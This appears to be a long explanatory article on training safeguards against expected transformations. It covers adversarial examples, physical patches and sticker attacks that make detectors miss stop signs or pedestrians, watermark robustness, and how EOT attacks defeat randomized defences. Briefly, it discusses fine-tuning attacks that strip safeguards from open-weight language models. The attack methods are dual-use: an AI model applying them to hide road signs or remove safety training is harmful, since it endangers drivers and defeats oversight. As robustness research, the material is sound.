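# Training safeguards against the transformations an adversary is expected to apply

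## What does it mean to train a safeguard against an expected transformation?

Some machine-learning safeguards have to keep working after someone alters the content or model they apply to. An invisible watermark that marks a picture as AI-generated has to survive cropping and compression. A detector of machine-written essays has to recognize them even after students reword them. A language model trained to refuse certain requests has to keep refusing after it is retrained, which anyone can do once its developer publishes the weights. One way to prepare is to guess these alterations, simulate them during training, and adjust the safeguard until it survives them.

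A transformation is any change to the protected thing before the safeguard is tested, such as a rotation, a paraphrase or a fine-tuning run (further training of an existing model on new data). The transformation family, T, is the set of changes a developer chooses to simulate, together with how often each one occurs. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, means optimising the average result over changes drawn at random from T. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) coined the name for a method used to attack image classifiers rather than protect them. Its best-known example is a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labels a rifle.

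### Losses, gradients and adversarial examples

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a program feeds the network an example, such as a photograph of a panda, and computes the loss, a number that is small when the network gives "panda" a high probability and large when it does not. The program then computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. It moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with other examples.

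The same calculation works on the picture. With the parameters fixed, we can compute how the loss responds to each pixel and move each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step, changing every pixel by the same tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the loss's slope at that pixel. On GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, an ε about the size of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record was enough to make the model classify a picture that still looked like a panda as a gibbon, with high confidence. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define an adversarial example as an input that is designed to make a model err but looks to a person like a valid input.

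Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such a small change matters because its effects add up across the input. Much of what a network computes is weighted sums. If an input has n values and the weights have average size m, shifting every value by ε in the damaging direction shifts the sum by εmn. A photograph can have more than a hundred thousand values, so the sum can shift substantially even though no pixel moves by more than ε.

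The obvious remedy is adversarial training, which means generating adversarial examples during training, labeling them correctly, and generating new ones as the network changes. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A network with ordinary training got 89.4% of the adversarial digits wrong, and adversarial training reduced that to 17.9%. As a control, they trained on random noise of the same maximum size instead of adversarial changes, and the error stayed at 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. Random changes mostly cancel out in the sum, so a network can train on many of them without encountering the one combination that causes the errors.

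### Threat models and adaptive attackers

A claim that a safeguard is robust means little unless it specifies what the safeguard is robust against. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this specification a threat model and divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. A threat model has to limit the attacker's capabilities, because an attacker who could do anything could alter a picture of a panda until it actually showed a gibbon, or flip bits in the classifier's memory.

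*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024), for example, studies open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. The attacker wants to undo a safeguard, for instance to recover knowledge about weapons that the developer has suppressed. The attacker has unrestricted access to the weights but a limited budget, such as 500 steps of fine-tuning. This budget is far less than training a language model from scratch requires, since an attacker with those resources would simply train one without safeguards. The threat model excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model without changing its weights. A working jailbreak would show something useful about the model but would not refute the claim about fine-tuning.

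An attacker is usually called white-box if they have the model's architecture and parameters, and black-box if they can only observe its outputs. Carlini and colleagues argue that even against a black-box attacker, a defender should not count on keeping the method of defence secret. This convention is Kerckhoffs' principle, from nineteenth-century cryptography, which lets a defender rely on the secrecy of a small replaceable key but not on the secrecy of the design. An attacker who knows the design and builds the attack around it is called an adaptive attacker. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against any other kind of attacker to be of very limited use.

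Gradient masking is a standard example of how a defence can look stronger than it is. Some defences happen to leave a network with gradients that are useless to an attacker. Off-the-shelf attacks that follow the gradient then fail, so the defence looks strong. But the damaging inputs still exist, and an attacker who knows about the defence can find them by querying the model repeatedly or by following the gradient of a different loss.

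How much computing power to grant the attacker is less settled. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of defences for language models, grants a large amount because it tests whether a defence works at all, not how much computing power it takes to break. Tamirisa and colleagues cap the amount because, once weights are released, raising the computing power needed to remove a safeguard is much of what a defender can hope to do.

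### The common template

Nearly every method in this family is a version of one formula:

minₓ  E[ L(t(x)) ] + λ · Q(x),  with t drawn at random from T

Here x is whatever the designer is free to change. The letter t stands for one transformation, and t(x) is the result of applying it to x. L is the loss, which is low when the designer gets the wanted result. E is the average over many draws of t from T, so common transformations count for more than rare ones. Q(x) measures how much quality the designer has given up, and λ sets how heavily that sacrifice counts. A watermark designer who sets λ high will get invisible marks that survive few transformations.

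Without Q, the problem often has a trivial solution. As Tamirisa and colleagues point out, a language model with random weights resists every fine-tuning attack, but it is useless. A watermark in large black letters survives compression but obscures the image.

The formula is easier to solve than it looks because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) states for this case. At each step, a training program draws a new handful of transformations, applies each one, computes the loss and its gradient, and updates using the average gradient. The gradient has to pass back through the transformation t, which works for rotation and blur but not for JPEG compression, because JPEG rounds numbers and rounding has no useful gradient. *HiDDeN* (Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018), an early neural watermark, was therefore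 trained on two smooth approximations of JPEG, and its marks survived real JPEG compression.

Four settings fill in the template differently.

| Setting | What the designer optimises | Transformation | Who or what applies it | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical object that must fool a camera | The colour pattern on the object's surface | Viewpoint, distance, lighting, camera noise, printing error | The physical world | The share of views that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen class |
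| Image watermark | An encoder that adds the mark and a decoder that reads it | Cropping, blur, compression, filters | Anyone who handles the image, with or without bad intent | The decoder still finds the mark or recovers its message, and rarely reports a mark that is not there |
| Detector of AI-written text | The detector's parameters | Paraphrase by another language model | Someone who wants AI text to pass as human | The detector still tells AI text from human text |
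| Released model weights | The weights themselves | A fine-tuning run | Anyone who downloads the model | The safeguard still holds after fine-tuning, and the model stays useful for other work |

The fit is looser in some rows than in others. For the physical object and the released weights, t acts directly on what the designer optimises. A watermark designer optimises two networks, but t acts on the picture that passes between them. Zhu and colleagues call the component that applies t during training the noise layer. In their description, which borrows the stock characters of cryptography, Alice marks the image, Eve distorts it, and Bob must still read the mark. For the text detector, t acts on the essays that the detector receives.

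Q also takes different forms. Athalye and colleagues penalise the visible difference between the altered object and the original, measured after the transformation, because what matters is how the object looks in the photograph. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) instead set a hard limit on how far the marked picture may differ from the original. Their paper, *SynthID-Image*, describes the watermark that Google has put on more than ten billion images and video frames. TAR, the method of Tamirisa and colleagues, adds a term that keeps the model's behaviour on harmless text close to what it was before.

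*RADAR* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2023) trains a detector of AI-written text. Detection leaves the text unchanged, so the risk is false accusation rather than visible degradation. A detector that flagged everything would catch every paraphrase, so the loss has three parts, for human text, AI text as the model wrote it, and AI text after paraphrase. *RADAR* also departs from the template because its paraphraser is a language model that trains alongside the detector and earns a reward whenever the detector takes its output for human writing. T is therefore no longer a fixed list that the designer wrote in advance.

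The rows differ most in who anticipates the transformations. In the physical case it is the attacker, the maker of the turtle, who anticipates camera angles and lighting that nobody chooses in order to defeat the attack. In the other three rows it is the defender, and the transformation may come from someone who wants the safeguard to fail and can study it before choosing what to do. The formula doesn't include this difference. The average over T is a natural goal when nobody is choosing transformations to cause failure, but a more doubtful one when an opponent is.

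### Three questions that recur

Designers usually choose the training transformations, T, by hand, and their choice may not include what the adversary does. Gowal and colleagues picked and tuned each transformation individually, looking for edits that leave a picture's content intact. Athalye and colleagues state that their method gives no guarantee outside the chosen distribution. The natural check is to test on a held-out transformation, one absent from training, but researchers can define "held out" too loosely. For example, a watermark trained on blur of one width and tested on blur of another may be reported as succeeding on an unseen distortion. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) describes this practice as usual in the field. It proposes replacing "seen" and "unseen" with three labels: absent from training altogether, inside the range of strengths used in training,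 and of a familiar type but outside that range.

**Did training succeed on T?** Including a transformation in T does not guarantee that the safeguard will withstand it. Some families make robustness impossible. Athalye and colleagues give the example of replacing every pixel with a random value, which no pattern can survive. Even when robustness is possible, a wider T generally requires a larger change to the object, which worsens the trade-off against Q. The transformations in T can also conflict. *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (2025), which adds watermarks during image generation, reports that the gradients for different transformations may disagree, so a plain average of them performs poorly. It instead uses a procedure from multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks. Success on T is easy to check by drawing hundreds or thousands of new transformations from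 T and counting the failures.

A safeguard that does well on average can still fail every time if the opponent can pick the worst transformation in T. Suppose T contains a hundred equally likely edits and a watermark survives ninety-nine of them. Its average survival rate is 99%, but an opponent who knows which edit removes it will succeed every time. Robustness against the most damaging transformation available is called worst-case robustness, and random testing is a poor way to measure it. In an extreme case worked out by Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion trials, and a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

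The formula for the worst case puts a maximum where the template has an average:

minₓ  max L(t(x)),  over all t in T

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the basis of adversarial training for image classifiers, with T as the set of all pixel changes below a fixed size. Each training step searches for the change in T that most increases the network's loss, then adjusts the network to reduce the loss on the change it found. If the loss were low even for the worst change in T, no change in T would fool the network. This guarantee doesn't cover changes outside T, and in practice it also depends on the search coming close to the worst change, which researchers usually can't confirm. Their networks kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, under the strongest attacks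 they tried.

For watermarks, Gowal and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the worst-case problem "remains largely unsolved". They train for the average over everyday edits and ask for adversarial robustness only where the attacker has limited information and computing power. Part of the protection then comes from outside the network, such as a cap on how many pictures a user may submit to the decoder. The cap slows an attacker who is looking by trial and error for an edit that defeats the watermark, but a decoder that anyone can download has no such cap.

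## How can a printed object fool a camera from many viewpoints?

In July 2017 it was unclear whether adversarial examples mattered in the physical world. A printed adversarial image could fool a classifier, but the photographs that showed this were taken from close up and nearly straight on. A moving car's camera sees a road sign from constantly changing distances and angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that these changes would defeat the attack.

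They altered 100 photographs of stop signs with three standard attacks, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. Their main target was YOLO, an object detector. Unlike a classifier, which gives one label to a whole picture, a detector also has to find each object in a scene and draw a box around it. At 0.5 m, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of the signs altered by an attack that takes many small gradient steps. At 1.5 m the figures were 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect on how many signs YOLO found. They then drove a car toward printed signs. YOLO mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two video frames and recognised it in the others. A majority vote over recent frames would still have identified it as a stop sign.

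Against a separate traffic-sign classifier, however, a one-step attack worked better at 1.5 m than at 0.5 m, probably because its coarser pattern showed up better from afar. Lu and colleagues concluded that each pattern works best at a particular distance. They ran only one small experiment on angle. They had also printed attacks not designed to survive a change of view, so they left open whether anyone could build an example that works under most viewing conditions. If nobody could, they thought adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

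Athalye (2017) responded about a week later in *Robust adversarial inputs*, which first confirmed how fragile the standard attack is. The attack had altered a picture of a cat so that a classifier labelled it a desktop computer, but enlarging the altered picture by 0.2% restored the label "tabby cat". Athalye then simulated random zooms, rotations and shifts while computing the alteration, and the resulting picture fooled the classifier under all of them. Athalye and colleagues developed this method into EOT and extended it to solid objects.

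### From one view to an average over views

An ordinary targeted attack starts from an image x, picks a wrong class y, and looks for an altered image x′ that the classifier will put in class y:

maximise  log P(y | x′),  with ‖x′ − x‖ < ε

P(y | x′) is the probability the classifier gives to y for the picture x′. The logarithm rises whenever the probability does and is easier to optimise. The condition on the right keeps the change to the pixels below ε. The objective includes no picture except x′, so the optimiser can settle on a pattern that works only at one exact size and position.

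EOT starts from the fact that the classifier never receives x′. It receives t(x′), the picture after some change of viewpoint or lighting, and the attacker doesn't know in advance which change it will be. The attacker therefore maximises the average over the transformation family:

maximise  E[ log P(y | t(x′)) ],  with t drawn at random from T

Athalye and colleagues also moved the cap to the average difference after the transformation, E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ]. This matters most for solid objects, where x is a texture, the flat sheet of colours that a graphics program wraps around a shape, and t(x) is a picture of the wrapped shape. Two equally large changes to the texture can differ greatly in how visible they are, depending on where they appear on the object.

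A hard cap on an average is awkward to enforce, so they replaced it with a penalty:

maximise  E[ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here d is distance in LAB, a colour space in which equal distances look about equally different to a person. Reversing the sign gives the common template, with −log P as the loss and the visible difference as Q.

The attacker can improve x′ step by step because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. To see why, suppose that T contained only k transformations, with probabilities p₁ to pₖ. The average loss would be

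p₁ L(t₁(x′)) + … + pₖ L(tₖ(x′))

The slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes. The weights p₁ to pₖ stay fixed, because altering the picture does not change how often each transformation occurs. So

∇ E[ L(t(x′)) ] = E[ ∇ L(t(x′)) ]

The same identity holds for a continuous range of transformations, such as every angle between two limits, as long as the loss is reasonably smooth. A small sample of transformations gives a noisy estimate of the right-hand side, but the errors point in different directions at different steps and largely cancel. For solid objects, Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 simulated views at each step. Generating new views took a lot of computation, so they reused up to 32 of the 40 from earlier steps.

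The averaging also explains why the finished pattern still fools the camera when the viewpoint changes. If darkening a pixel helps the attack in one view and hurts it equally in another, the two slopes cancel and the pixel stays as it was, while changes that help in most views add up.

### Rendering and printing inside T

Passing the gradient back through t is easy when t only rotates or zooms a flat picture. A picture of a solid object involves perspective, lighting and hidden surfaces, which looks much harder. But for any one choice of pose, lighting and camera, every pixel on the screen is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant:

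t(x) = Mx + b

The matrix M records which texture pixels contribute to each screen pixel, and with what weights. The vector b holds everything that doesn't depend on the texture, such as the background. Graphics programs already work out where each screen pixel falls on the texture, and Athalye and colleagues modified one to output this information. They computed M and b anew for each pose. To pass the slopes back from the screen to the texture, the calculation adds up, for each texture pixel, the slopes of the screen pixels it contributed to, using the same weights. A texture pixel on the far side of the turtle doesn't contribute to any screen pixel, so that pose leaves it unchanged.

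Printing adds an error of its own. Colour 3D printers reproduce colours inaccurately, and the printer in this experiment erred differently from one print to the next. An earlier attack on face recognition, which used printed eyeglass frames, had corrected for the printer with a map of the colours it could produce. A fixed map is little help when the error varies. Athalye and colleagues instead treated the error as one more random transformation, which scales and shifts each colour channel by a random amount. They sampled from these ranges, with colour values running from 0 to 1:

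| What varies | Flat images | Printed objects |
|---|---|---|
| Size or distance | Scale 0.9 to 1.4 | Camera distance 2.5 to 3.0 units |
| Rotation | −22.5° to 22.5° | Any |
| Position | Anywhere within the frame | −0.05 to 0.05 units |
| Lighting | Add −0.05 to 0.05 | Add −0.15 to 0.15; multiply by 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Colour error in each channel | None | Add −0.15 to 0.15; multiply by 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Camera noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |

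For printed objects, the simulated views cover every rotation angle but only a narrow range of distances. The farthest simulated camera is 20% farther away than the nearest, whereas Lu's group had tripled the distance. This version of EOT therefore addressed the objection about angle much more fully than the one about distance.

### Flat images, rendered objects and two prints

All the experiments attacked Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The attacker had full access to the classifier's parameters. Athalye and colleagues picked the attacker's target class at random and measured success as the share of views that the classifier assigned to that class. This measure is strict because any other wrong answer counts as a failure.

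The flat-image test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with each altered version tested under 1,000 newly drawn transformations. Mean success was 96.4%. The classifier recognised the original photographs in 70.0% of transformed views and the altered ones in 0.9%. The 3D test used ten rendered models, including a barrel, a dog and a taxi, with 20 target classes each. Over 100 random poses per object, mean success was 83.4%, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points and a long tail of objects that worked poorly.

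Researchers printed two objects, a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of photographs, gave another wrong label in 16%, and correctly labelled it a turtle in 2%. For the baseball, the corresponding figures were 59%, 31% and 10%. Many of the other wrong labels were similar to the target. The turtle's most common label after "rifle" was "revolver", and the baseball was often labelled "coffee" or "bakery". The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

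The test covered only two objects and one classifier, and someone took the photographs while walking around the objects rather than from randomly chosen viewpoints. It still showed that one fixed pattern can fool a classifier from most sides, even when the pattern was optimised only against a rough simulation of printing and photography.

Athalye and colleagues found that the alteration has to be more visible as T widens. Surviving rotations of up to 30° requires less alteration than surviving rotation, shifting and rescaling together, and solid objects require more than flat pictures. If the attacker can alter the object only very slightly, there may be no alteration that works across T. EOT guarantees nothing outside T, so an attacker who needs more certainty has to model the real conditions more precisely. The results also undermine defences that randomly transform each picture before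 classifying it, since an attacker can include those transformations in T.

### Road signs and the gap between classifiers and detectors

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, thought that a purely simulated T might miss subtle physical effects. Their method, RP2 (Robust Physical Perturbations), also averages the loss over many views, but it takes some of them from real photographs of the sign at different distances and angles and in different light, and adds simulated crops and brightness changes. A mask confines the alteration to chosen areas of the sign, which can be shaped like graffiti. A penalty called the non-printability score grows when the pattern contains colours that a printer can't reproduce.

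Researchers attached black and white stickers to a real stop sign so that a classifier would read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. In the laboratory, the attack succeeded at all 15 tested combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60° to the side. From a car moving at up to 20 mph, it succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled video frames. Some laboratory successes were narrow. At 5 feet and 45°, for example, the classifier gave the speed limit sign a probability of 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31.

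The classifier was a small four-layer network that distinguished 17 kinds of sign. It didn't have to locate the sign in each picture because Eykholt and colleagues cropped the pictures by hand first. When they later used partly random crops, the attack's success rate fell to about 70%.

In a second paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the published RP2 pictures and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Cropping tightly around a sign and resizing the crop to a standard size removes most of the effect of distance, so the cropping explained some of RP2's apparent robustness to distance. A detector has to draw its own box and seldom draws it exactly, so the pattern reaches the labelling stage slightly shifted and rescaled, differently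 each time. No car needs a classifier for signs that someone has already cropped, so Lu's group saw no particular threat in an attack on one.

RP2 was not designed to fool detectors, and its failure against them showed only that its T lacked the variation they introduce. Within months, two groups added that variation. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) took frames from videos of a camera approaching stop signs and minimised Faster R-CNN's average "stop sign" score across them. Their three patterns hid the sign in at least 90% of frames when pasted digitally into videos, but two of them had little effect when printed and stuck to a real sign. Faster R-CNN detected the sign with the first pattern in 65% of frames, compared with 58% for a smaller unaltered sign nearby. Only the third pattern, by far the most garish, made a clear difference, with the altered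 sign detected in 37% of frames and the unaltered one in 74%.

In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), the RP2 team of Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues widened T to include simulated changes in the sign's position, size and perspective within a scene. They also changed the loss. Their target, YOLO v2, divides a picture into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each, and a sign goes undetected only if every box scores below the detection threshold, so they minimised the highest stop-sign score in any box. A poster covering the whole sign hid it in 85.6% of laboratory frames and 72.5% of outdoor frames, and stickers hid it in 85% and 63.5%. The poster also hid the sign from Faster R-CNN, which was not used to design it, in 85.9% of laboratory frames but only 40.2% of outdoor ones.

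Later work suggests that the original RP2 target was easy to fool. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) made separate patterns for several classifiers, using simulated transformations much like EOT's, and moved a camera toward the printed signs. Among classifiers trained on the same American signs, the attack success rate was 100% against the small RP2 network, 52% to 61% against a larger one, and zero against a third. All three were more than 99% accurate on ordinary pictures, so accuracy did not predict which would fail. When they trained the third design on German signs, however, a conspicuous pattern fooled it every time.

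### Commercial cars

A real-world attacker usually can't see the parameters of the car's software, so they have to build the pattern against a publicly available model and hope that it transfers. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested how often it does. They rebuilt three published attacks meant to hide signs, including RP2, using two stand-in models for each. They drove four recent car models from major brands past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs, repeating every test three times.

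The attacks failed completely in 28 of 30 combinations of attack, stand-in model, car and sign. In the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign function, they succeeded in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. The car tests took place in sunshine at 5 mph, so they show little about other conditions. But a few cars can evidently be vulnerable even when an attack rarely works in general.

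While looking for the cause, Wang and colleagues found a feature they call spatial memorisation. They showed a car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign, waited up to a minute, and drove on. Three of the four cars kept the sign and its location in memory until they had passed the spot.

Memory of this kind changes how often an attack must succeed. Suppose a car has five independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack hides the sign 50% of the time when measured frame by frame. The car keeps the sign in memory after a single detection, so the attack works only if it succeeds all five times, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. An attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once, which at the same rate has a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

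Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to success rates measured at different distances. Against the model it was built for, RP2 hid the sign almost always beyond 20 m but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 m. Its average success rate was 56.8%, and its estimated success rate against a system with memory was 6.6%. That estimate was calculated by multiplying the probabilities as if successes were independent, so the true figure would be higher if successes tend to occur together.

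EOT maximises an average over views, but an attacker hiding a sign from a car that remembers earlier frames must also succeed at the hardest point of the car's approach, which a high average doesn't guarantee.

Memorisation alone does not explain the road results, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Much of the failure probably came from the attacks transferring poorly from the stand-in models to the cars' unknown software.

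### Patches in 2025 and 2026

Most recent physical tests use adversarial patches, which are printed patterns attached to an object or placed near it. The idea came directly from EOT. Athalye and colleagues report that Brown and colleagues used the algorithm to make a small patch that causes a chosen error in any scene. A patch can be conspicuous, so the penalty Q usually encourages smooth patterns and printable colours rather than invisibility.

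Some of these patches work well in simple conditions. In a test for *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a person stood in the road with an A4 patch on the chest while a car approached. The detector missed the person completely, but found them with a confidence above 0.9 when the paper was blank. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports fairly stable results for 24 cm patches, with 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle. But the patches in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), which were built to survive changes of scale, failed under most shifts and rotations of the wearer in a set of deliberately difficult trials.

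An attacker who relies on simulation can also choose the wrong design to print. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tried to hide cars from a detector looking down from 40 to 60 m. In simulation, strips laid on the ground around a car cut the detector's confidence by 85.5%, and a patch on the roof cut it by 72.6%. When they printed both and filmed them beside a street, the roof patch worked better. It cut confidence by 66% to 80%, while the strips cut it by 57% in one test and 25% in another. The roof patch was less reliable in a car park, where it cut confidence by as little as 25% in direct sun.

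Woo and Lee also tried adding simulated rain, fog, snow and other weather to T. In simulation, the resulting roof patch cut confidence by only 53.8%, and it did worse than the original patch even on pictures with simulated weather. They concluded that weather training does not necessarily help. But adding weather also lowered mean average precision, which scores how well the detector finds and locates cars overall, from 6.0% to 4.1%. A lower score means a stronger attack, so whether the wider T helped depends on whether the attacker wants to reduce confidence or mean average precision.

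The most detailed recent measurements come from Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*. They made patches using EOT, attached them to seven objects such as road signs, a laptop and a book, and photographed each from about 300 positions. The patches produced the attacker's chosen label in 45.3% of photographs. For comparison, they predicted the result in the way researchers often test patches, by warping a flat image of the patch and pasting it into a picture of the scene. That method predicted 51.7%, which looks like a small error until the results are split by distance and angle:

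| Distance | Angle from head-on | Success of printed patch | Prediction from flat image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0% | 47.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% |
| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 8.3% |

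The printed patch almost never worked close up and from the side, although the flat simulation predicted success in three cases out of five. Yuan and Zhang attribute the error to the pasted image, which still looks much as it does from the front at angles where a real patch would be foreshortened or partly out of sight. A steep angle alone does not make the patch fail, since the highest success rate in the table is also at more than 45°, from 1 to 3 m away. When they simulated the patch's geometry more faithfully during EOT training, it worked over a wider range of views.

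## What happens when the other side knows the transformations and responds?

In the experiments with printed objects, nobody adjusted the camera's software after seeing the pattern. Many safeguards are used against opponents who do adjust, and the outcome then depends on which side has to settle on its method first.

Suppose a defender can protect a watermark against blurring or against cropping, but not both, and an attacker can make only one of these edits. The watermark survives (scored as 1) if the defender protected it against the edit the attacker makes, and is lost (scored as 0) otherwise.

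| | Attacker blurs | Attacker crops |
|---|---|---|
| Defender covers blurring | 1 | 0 |
| Defender covers cropping | 0 | 1 |

An attacker who learns the defender's choice first makes the other edit, and the watermark never survives. If the defender learns the attacker's choice first, it always survives. If both choose blindly at random, it survives half the time. Writing u(d, a) for the entry in the table when the defender chooses d and the attacker chooses a, the two extremes are

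max over d of min over a of u(d, a) = 0  (the defender commits first)

min over a of max over d of u(d, a) = 1  (the attacker commits first)

Moving second never hurts in a game like this, because the second player can always ignore what they have learned.

If the defender tosses a fair coin to choose between protecting against blurring and protecting against cropping, the watermark survives half the time, even if the attacker knows about the coin but can't see how it lands. A biased coin does worse. If the defender covers blurring 70% of the time and the attacker knows it, the attacker crops and the watermark survives only 30% of the time. Randomness appeals to a defender who follows Kerckhoffs' principle, since the procedure can be public as long as each toss is secret. But this assumes that each edit defeats only one of the two protections. An attacker who finds a third edit that defeats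 both can remove the watermark however the coin lands.

### Classifiers that randomly transform their input

A slight enlargement had defeated the attack on Athalye's cat picture, so it seemed that a classifier might stop many attacks by randomly transforming each picture before labelling it. Even an attacker who knew every possible transformation wouldn't know which one the classifier would pick.

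Two such defences appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. Xie and colleagues resized each picture from 299 pixels square to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then put it at a random position in a blank frame 331 pixels square, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. Guo and colleagues tested five transformations, including two new ones with a random element. One drops random pixels and fills the gaps, and the other, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images.

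Both defences did fairly well in their designers' own tests. Guo and colleagues' best transformation kept accuracy above 60% under the strongest attack, and they considered it "particularly crucial" that the attacker couldn't see the random choices. The strongest attack Xie and colleagues tried left accuracy at 32.8%, counting only pictures the classifier had originally labelled correctly. That attack optimised against a small fixed set of sizes and positions, and they thought covering many more was computationally impossible.

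In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that an attacker can use EOT to defeat the randomized defense. The attacker doesn't have to work through all 12,528 combinations, because a few new draws from the defender's own distribution are enough at each step. Xie's attack used a fixed set of combinations, and the pattern it found worked for few others. Drawing new combinations at every step produces a pattern that works for nearly all of them.

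The attack cut the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero despite Xie's defence, and the classifier gave every picture the wrong label the attacker had chosen. No pixel changed by more than about 3% of the brightness range. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier got the same picture wrong ten times out of ten.

Some of Guo's transformations have no useful gradient. For these, the attack used the real transformation to compute the classifier's output but a smooth approximation to compute the gradient, in some cases treating the transformation as if it left the picture unchanged. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. The attack reduced accuracy to zero for the strongest of Guo's defences.

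Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from the conference that had no mathematical guarantee but were claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the researchers' new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

One possible response is to add much more randomness, as Raff and colleagues did in 2019 with Barrage of Random Transforms, or BaRT. It draws on ten groups of transformations, including JPEG compression, swirling, zooming and colour changes. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), it randomly chooses which to apply, in what order and how strongly. Raff and colleagues tested BaRT against an attack that averages over the randomness, and still reported 24 times the accuracy of earlier defences under attack.

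That attack turned out to be weak. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT and trained it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The defended model labelled 88.1% of unaltered pictures correctly. An attack in Raff's style reduced accuracy to 52.3%, and using exact gradients wherever they existed reduced it to 25.2%.

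Raff's team had trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and used the gradients of most of these networks. Each output pixel in these networks can depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, but cropping a 224-pixel-wide picture can move pixels much farther. The imitations were so poor that assuming the transformations did nothing produced a stronger attack, which left accuracy at 36.5%.

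Sitawarin and colleagues then built the best random defence they could, choosing from 33 transformations that all had usable gradients and tuning their strengths automatically. Plain EOT reduced its accuracy only from 89.0% to 70.8%. Their improved attack reduced it to 6.3%.

The difference came mostly from noise. When a defence applies many transformations in random order, the gradients vary between draws, and the average of a few draws is a poor estimate of the average over all of them. Sitawarin and colleagues reduced this noise in several ways. They averaged the classifier's scores across draws and computed a single loss from the result, whereas plain EOT computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses. They also changed how the gradient passes through the network and used an optimiser that carries over momentum from earlier steps. With the new optimiser alone, accuracy fell more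 slowly, and only to 23%.

So if plain EOT fails to break a random defence, this is weak evidence that the defence works. The attacker may simply need a better way to average. Randomness did help somewhat on CIFAR-10, as this comparison by Sitawarin and colleagues shows:

| Defence | Imagenette, unaltered | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 0% | 95.1% | 0% |
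| Adversarial training (Mądry's method) | 78.3% | 37.1% | 81.9% | 45.3% |
| Random transformations | 89.0% | 6.3% | 81.1% | 29.9% |
| Both | 88.8% | 8.7% | 80.7% | 41.3% |

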